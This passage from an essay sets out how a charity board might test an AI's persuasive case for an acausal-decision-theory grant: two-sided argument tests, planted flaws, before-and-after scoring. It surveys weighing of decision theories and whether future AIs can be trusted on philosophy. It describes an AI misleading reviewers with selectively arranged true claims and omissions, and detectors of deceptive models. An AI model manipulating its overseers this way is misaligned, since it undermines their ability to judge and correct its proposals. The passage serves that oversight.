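| Standard, with an instruction to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |

Without the instruction, the AI was about equally persuasive arguing for or against the theory. With it, the AI's arguments for the false side had about two thirds less effect, partly because the AI sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. A board should give its AI the same instruction, since doing so takes almost no effort.

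The board would run the test on step 5 by randomly dividing outside reviewers into two groups. One group would read the AI's best case for the step, and the other its best case against. The AI would write both under the same length limit and the same instruction to be accurate. Suppose 70 percent of the first group accept the step and 70 percent of the second group reject it. The two cases can't both be sound, because their conclusions contradict each other. At least one unsound case has therefore convinced 70 percent of its readers, so these reviewers' approval is weak evidence that an argument is sound.

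If most people in both groups accept the step, that is a better sign, but they may have leaned that way before reading anything. A third group that reads neither case would show whether they did. The test also assumes that the AI tries equally hard on both sides, which the board can't fully verify. And it needs more people than a board has. With 50 reviewers in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is roughly 19 percentage points, and with six in each it is over 50.

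Even an accurate AI can mislead. When the AI was instructed to be accurate, only 5.9 percent of its claims for the conspiracy theories were false, yet belief in the theories still rose. Costello and colleagues attribute this to the AI selecting or arranging true statements to suggest something false. The foundation's AI could truthfully say that space looks flat, that a large universe may hold many agents, and that people who take one box tend to leave richer, without mentioning the agents who share the board's values. A reviewer could check every citation and still miss the omission.

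### Planting flaws

A more direct test is to plant errors for human reviewers, as for the AI critics. Each altered version of the ten steps has one flaw, such as the word "counterpart" changing meaning between steps 2 and 4. The AI writes the most convincing case it can for each version and for the original. Each reviewer reads one version and either approves it or says where it fails. A reviewer should be credited with finding the flaw only if they point to the right place.

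Suppose 30 people read flawed versions of an argument, and 12 find the flaw while the other 18 approve. Another 30 read the original, and 24 approve. If the original is sound, reviewers approve the sound argument 1.33 times as often as the flawed versions (80 percent compared with 60 percent). One reviewer's approval then raises the chance that an argument is sound from 20 percent to only 25 percent. With so few people, the true rate of finding flaws could be anywhere from about 25 to 58 percent.

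A good result on a test with planted flaws is harder to interpret than a bad one, because planted flaws may be easier to find than those that training produces. Wen and colleagues found a similar difference with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier detectors of this kind were nearly perfect at recognizing a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but theirs did little better than guessing on models that had become misleading through ordinary training. These models also made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

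The board can make the test harder by showing the flawed versions to one group of reviewers, keeping the ones that fooled the most people, and measuring the detection rate with a new group. The test still covers only flaws that somebody thought of.

### Scoring the steps first, and without the prose

Board members should write down a probability for each step before they read the AI's case, and again afterward. The differences show how much the case changed their confidence in each step. Step 9, the claim that the board cares about suffering equally wherever it occurs, is a useful control because the AI has no evidence about it. If members become more confident of step 9 after reading about the size of the universe, the writing has probably made them more favorable to the whole proposal.

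People also change their minds when they learn something, and their first guess about step 5 may be very unreliable, so a large change doesn't prove manipulation. People may also stick to a number they have written down, so the first scores should stay private.

A third round of scoring a month or more later would also help, and none of the ten steps requires a vote this month. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AIs' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. People forget good arguments as well as bad ones, so fading doesn't show that the case was unsound. But a member who still approves and can explain why is a better guide than one who was impressed on the day.

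The board can also show some reviewers only the bare steps and others the steps with the AI's prose. If approval is much higher with the prose, someone should find out which passages made the difference. Reviewers may be mistaking fluency for good reasoning, as AI judges sometimes do, or the prose may contain evidence that the bare steps leave out. Reviewers may also reject a bare step just because they don't understand it. If the AI also wrote the steps, removing the prose doesn't remove the AI's influence.

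The board should put its questions to the AI in writing and limit the length of the answers. In the 2025 study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from it, and the figure for GPT-4.5 was 52 percent. Written questions would give the board fewer chances to follow up on vague answers. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, an answer that only clarifies something can guide later checks but doesn't count as evidence for the claim, and the board could adopt the same rule.

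People also tend to argue less with an AI than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it. The board could therefore have one member answer the AI's case in front of the others before anyone votes.

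## Deciding when some steps stay unsettled

Suppose reviewers of the foundation's grant find that the arithmetic is correct and the conclusion follows from the steps. They still disagree about step 6, the claim that correlation without causation should count. Nobody has a firm estimate for step 5, which is how much evidence the board's choice gives about agents with other values. The board still has to decide how to use the $10 million, because leaving it in the usual programs is also a decision.

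It could turn the grant down, fund something smaller that is also worth funding for ordinary reasons, weigh the rival decision theories against each other, or postpone the decision.

### Refusing by default

The board can refuse on the grounds that the AI hasn't made its case, without showing that ECL is wrong. It turns down most applicants for the same reason. The $10 million then goes to work whose results the board can measure. If most of the acausal arguments that reach the board are unsound, refusing will usually be right.

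Refusing by default until step 6 is settled may well mean refusing forever, since philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for decades. A board with that rule acts as if it were certain of CDT, even though it reviewed the question and found it open.

### A smaller grant that costs the board nothing

*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the open box is empty. The closed box holds $1 million if a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time expected the player to take only that box. Under CDT, it makes no difference whether she also takes the empty box. Under EDT, leaving it raises her expected winnings from $10,000 to $990,000. So anyone with even a little confidence in EDT has a reason to leave the empty box and no reason to take it.

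The board may be able to find a grant like that. Suppose its staff expect a study of how nerves signal pain to relieve as much suffering per dollar as the usual programs. The study is also basic science, which some counterparts are supposed to value. The board may gain by funding it if EDT is right, and loses nothing if CDT is right or if its choice is no evidence about agents with other values. The board therefore doesn't have to settle step 5 or step 6 first.

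The claim that the study is just as good is the weak point, because an AI trying to get a grant approved could search hundreds of science projects for one with a flattering estimate. The staff should score the project alongside ordinary applications, without knowing that anyone proposed it on acausal grounds. The expected gain is also smaller than the AI promised, since a concession that gives up nothing is mainly evidence of other concessions that give up little.

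### Weighing the decision theories

*Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (MacAskill 2016) proposes that decision theory should take into account uncertainty about which decision theory is correct. Someone who is 90 percent confident in CDT and 10 percent confident in EDT could then do what EDT recommends, instead of just following CDT, when the stakes are much higher according to EDT.

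Two of his cases show why this is appealing. In the first, the open box holds a stick of gum, and the closed box holds a million doses of a cure if the predictor foresaw that the player would take only that box. Leaving the gum seems right. In the second, the open box holds a million doses for certain, and the closed box holds another million plus the gum, on the same condition. Here, taking both boxes seems right. But EDT recommends taking only the closed box in both cases, and CDT recommends taking both boxes in both cases. Weighing the stakes explains why our judgment switches, because only a stick of gum is at stake according to CDT in the first case and according to EDT in the second. MacAskill and later coauthors also ran a study in which people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake according to EDT.

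The simplest way to weigh the theories is to multiply the value of an act under each theory by one's confidence in that theory, then add the results. Suppose the open box holds one dose of a cure, and the closed box holds ten doses or none. With a 99 percent reliable predictor, taking only the closed box saves 8.8 more lives in expectation under EDT, and taking both saves one more life under CDT. A player with 1 percent confidence in EDT and 99 percent in CDT should take both, since 0.01 × 8.8 is much less than 0.99 × 1. The evidentialist's wager applies the same method to a large universe.

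But if other agents face the same choice and reason alike, the stakes rise under EDT but not under CDT. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that EDT's stakes would have to grow by a factor of 11.25 to change the verdict. About 1,025 other agents would be enough, even if the player's choice made each of them only 1 percentage point more likely to leave the open box. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that an altruist should usually follow EDT, even if she is far more confident in CDT. The same reasoning works for functional decision theory.

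The foundation's case is even more lopsided if the board accepts all of the AI's inputs. As in the earlier calculation, one unit is the relief that the full $100 million budget buys. The grant loses about 0.05 units under CDT and gains about 0.04 per fully correlated counterpart under EDT. With 1 percent confidence in EDT, about 130 counterparts are enough to favor approval, because 0.01 × 0.04 × 130 is 0.052. With a billion counterparts, the calculation strongly favors approval whether the board's confidence in EDT is 1 percent or 50 percent.

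All of this assumes that the board's choice is as much evidence about agents with other values as about agents who share its own. If the correlation with agents who have other values is only one third as strong, as Finnveden guesses, the grant loses about 0.012 units per counterpart under EDT, and the same weighing counts heavily against it. The wager therefore makes step 6 nearly irrelevant, and the decision depends on step 5, for which the board has no firm estimate.

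### Objections to the wager

Weighing the two theories requires a common scale. Moral philosophers have struggled with a similar problem, such as how to compare the stakes for a utilitarian with the stakes for someone who thinks killing is always forbidden. MacAskill and colleagues think decision theory is an easier case, because EDT and CDT disagree about which probabilities to use, but a life saved can be worth the same under both.

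A critic could object that this scale is biased toward EDT. Total utilitarians care about the sum of everyone's welfare, and average utilitarians care about the average. If we set the scale so that both views have equal stakes in a world with one person, the total view will far outweigh the average view in any large population. Some philosophers reject that scale for this reason. MacAskill and colleagues reply that their own scale can also favor CDT. In their example, a player gives her winnings to charity, while her evil twin makes the same choice for half the money and gives his to a cause that undoes her work. The stakes under EDT fall from $9,600 to $4,800, while the stakes under CDT remain $10,000.

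So the scale doesn't favor EDT by definition. In a large universe, though, MacAskill and colleagues expect cases like the evil twin to be rare, and EDT will nearly always win. Anyone who finds it absurd that a theory she gives 1 percent should run her life will be no happier after this reply. (Her complaint is close to the one about fanaticism.)

The board might also doubt that it should weigh theories at all. On the rival view, "my favorite theory", people should follow whichever theory they find most likely. A board that is unsure which of these views to adopt needs a further theory to choose between them, and then another if it is unsure about that one. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge. They assume it has some solution, and they leave open whether people ought to weigh decision theories.

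The wager also depends on step 9. Under EDT, distant agents raise the stakes only for someone who cares about what happens where those agents are. If the foundation's charter limits it to helping patients in one country, the distant agents' choices add nothing to the stakes.

For an infinite universe, MacAskill and colleagues consider a rule that compares acts by their expected value within larger and larger regions around the agent. Under this rule, the stakes for EDT grow without limit, so any confidence in EDT above zero is enough for the wager to work. But the rule's ranking of acts can reverse if the same people live the same lives in different places, which is hard to accept.

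MacAskill's 2016 article argued that taking decision-theoretic uncertainty seriously produces strong new arguments for CDT, a conclusion in tension with the later paper. If people favor taking one box in Newcomb's problem mostly because the closed box may hold a thousand times as much as the open one, their intuition is only weak evidence that EDT is correct. A board that agrees should lower its confidence in EDT, but under the wager this would barely change what the board does.

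### Postponing

MacAskill and colleagues imagine a book from the year 10,000 with a proof of the correct decision theory that convinces everyone. Reading it costs $5. If ten lives depended on the choice between the boxes, it would seem reckless not to pay. The board can't buy such a book, and its closest alternative is to postpone the decision.

The square-root model gives a rough idea of the value of better information. Suppose the ratio between the correlations is equally likely to be one or zero. If the board acts now, its best grant is $2.7 million, with an expected gain of 1.4 percent. If it could learn the ratio first, it would give $10 million half the time and nothing the other half, for an average gain of 2.7 percent. The even odds are invented, and waiting might not reveal the ratio. Still, the board can refuse now and make the grant next year, but it can't recover money already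 spent on a landscape.

The board would probably lose little directly by waiting. It can spend this year's $10 million on its usual programs and fund any later compromise from later budgets, losing one year of whatever benefit the compromise would have brought. Setting the money aside would be worse, because some people would go without help in the meantime.

Waiting has two further disadvantages, but only if the AI is right about correlation. The board's decision to wait is evidence that its counterparts wait too, and some of their civilizations may not last long enough to reconsider. Also, if a later board learned what its counterparts had chosen, it could no longer cite correlation as a reason to cooperate, even if everyone would have done better by cooperating earlier.

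Reopening the question too often is also a practical danger. Suppose the AI's argument is unsound and the board has a 20 percent chance of approving it at each review. If the reviews are independent, the board has a 67 percent chance of approving it at least once in five reviews. The board should write down now what would justify another review, and a better-written version of the same case shouldn't count.

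### Whether later reasoners could be trusted

Many of the better-informed reasoners the board might wait for would be AIs. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith distinguishes the ability to do philosophy in ways people would endorse on reflection from the disposition to do so. These AIs would need both. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the ability and worries more about the disposition.

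People can grade a forecast once the date has passed, but philosophers never get that kind of feedback. They can see which view people settle on, but not whether it is right. For some questions, especially in ethics, there may be no objectively correct answer, only one that particular people would accept after thinking it over. Carlsmith lists decision theory among the subjects where a wrong approach by AIs could be catastrophic, because their approach might affect how they handle conflict and negotiation.

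His suggested order of work supports postponing. People would first build AIs that are safe and useful on less delicate tasks, then use them to learn how to make AIs trustworthy on the delicate ones. That work would include training on good examples of philosophical reasoning in live decisions, having experts grade the results, watching how an AI's views change when it has room to reflect, and inspecting its internal reasoning. He makes an exception for manipulation, which people must address from the start because they will depend on AIs throughout. The foundation faces the same risk of manipulation on a small scale if the AI seeking the grant also advises the board on when to reopen the question.

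In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60 percent chance that AIs could in principle answer the major moral questions correctly. He doesn't estimate when, so a board that waits for such AIs can't say how long it will wait.

In one of his proposals, philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. The best of those AIs then grade the next generation, and the process repeats. This works only if each grader can recognize philosophy better than its own. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people generally can, but a reader of Forethought's newsletter, which published the essay, said this wasn't at all obvious. The agreement among the expert raters in Cooper and colleagues' dataset is mildly encouraging about the first round, in which philosophers do the grading, but there is no evidence yet about much later rounds.

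Another proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to train many AIs with different habits of reasoning. Some might rely heavily on intuitions about cases, while others put more weight on simplicity. People would find out which habits do best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and mathematics, then trust the AIs with those habits on the other questions. But two AIs could do equally well on every checkable question and still disagree about step 6. Another comment on the essay suggested also asking whether the most successful AIs' basic principles seem plausible in their own right. That sounds sensible, but it again requires people to judge philosophical claims.

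Bentham's Bulldog would combine several methods and trust the answers they agree on. That agreement would be real evidence if the methods were independent, but today's models have overlapping training data, so their agreement about decision theory is much weaker evidence.

Carlsmith also points out that people often get philosophical questions wrong without catastrophe. The dangerous mistakes are the ones nobody can later correct. By that standard, the board could survive a single bad $10 million grant. Giving the AI standing authority to make acausal grants without a vote would be much riskier, and the board should postpone that even if it approves something small now.

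### The completed record

The record below is for the invented case and assumes the board accepts step 9. "Blank" means the evidence doesn't support a number.

| Step | Who checked it | Method | Result | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents exist beyond our reach | A cosmologist and a biologist | Outside opinions | Plausible. Probability: blank | An independent origin of life, or evidence about the size of space |
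| 2. Many are counterparts | Outside reviewers and AI critics | Fixed definitions, written objections | Likely if space is infinite and similar everywhere. Otherwise blank | Evidence about how other kinds of minds reason |
| 3. Some value landscapes or science, and some could relieve suffering cheaply | A psychologist and the board | Studies of human values | Some support for science, little for landscapes. Share of counterparts: blank | A reason why many kinds of agents would want landscapes |
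| 4. Approval is evidence of similar concessions | Two AIs, one unaware of the grant | Separate estimates, consistency tests | Holds for near-copies. Strength for others: blank | An account of what the vote adds to the AI's recommendation |
| 5. It is evidence about agents with other values | AI debaters and outside reviewers | Debate, arguments for both sides | Unsettled. Ratio of correlations: blank | Good evidence that the ratio is above or below 0.49 |
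| 6. Such evidence counts | Defenders of CDT and of its rivals | Debate, repeated with sides swapped | Disputed | A new argument that moves people on both sides |
| 7. A fair compromise asks about $10 million | An accountant and an economist | Sums redone under several rules | Sums correct. Amount: blank, since the rules and returns tried give anything from nothing to $29 million | A reason to prefer one rule, and an answer to Treutlein's open question about what agents do without a deal |
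| 8. The expected gain elsewhere exceeds the loss here | An accountant | Sensitivity test | Correct on the AI's inputs, reversed if the ratio is below 0.49 | A firm result at step 5 or 7 |
| 9. Suffering counts equally everywhere | The board | Private votes before and after reading the AI's case | Accepted | Legal advice on the charter, or a change of mind |
| 10. The conclusion follows from 6, 8 and 9 | A proof assistant, and a person who reads the notation | Formal proof, comparison with the English | Valid | An error in the translation |

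On this record, none of the four options leads the board to approve the full $10 million.

- If it refuses by default, all $10 million goes to the usual programs.
- If it looks for a smaller grant that is good on other grounds, it refuses the $10 million and funds a science project only if the staff rank it level with their ordinary work. The amount stays blank until they find one.
- If it weighs the decision theories, the answer depends on the missing ratio. Finnveden's one third would mean a grant of about $1.2 million, but a guess isn't enough to fill in the blank, so the board has no basis for approving the $10 million.
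- If it postpones, it spends the $10 million as usual this year and reopens the question when something in the last column happens.
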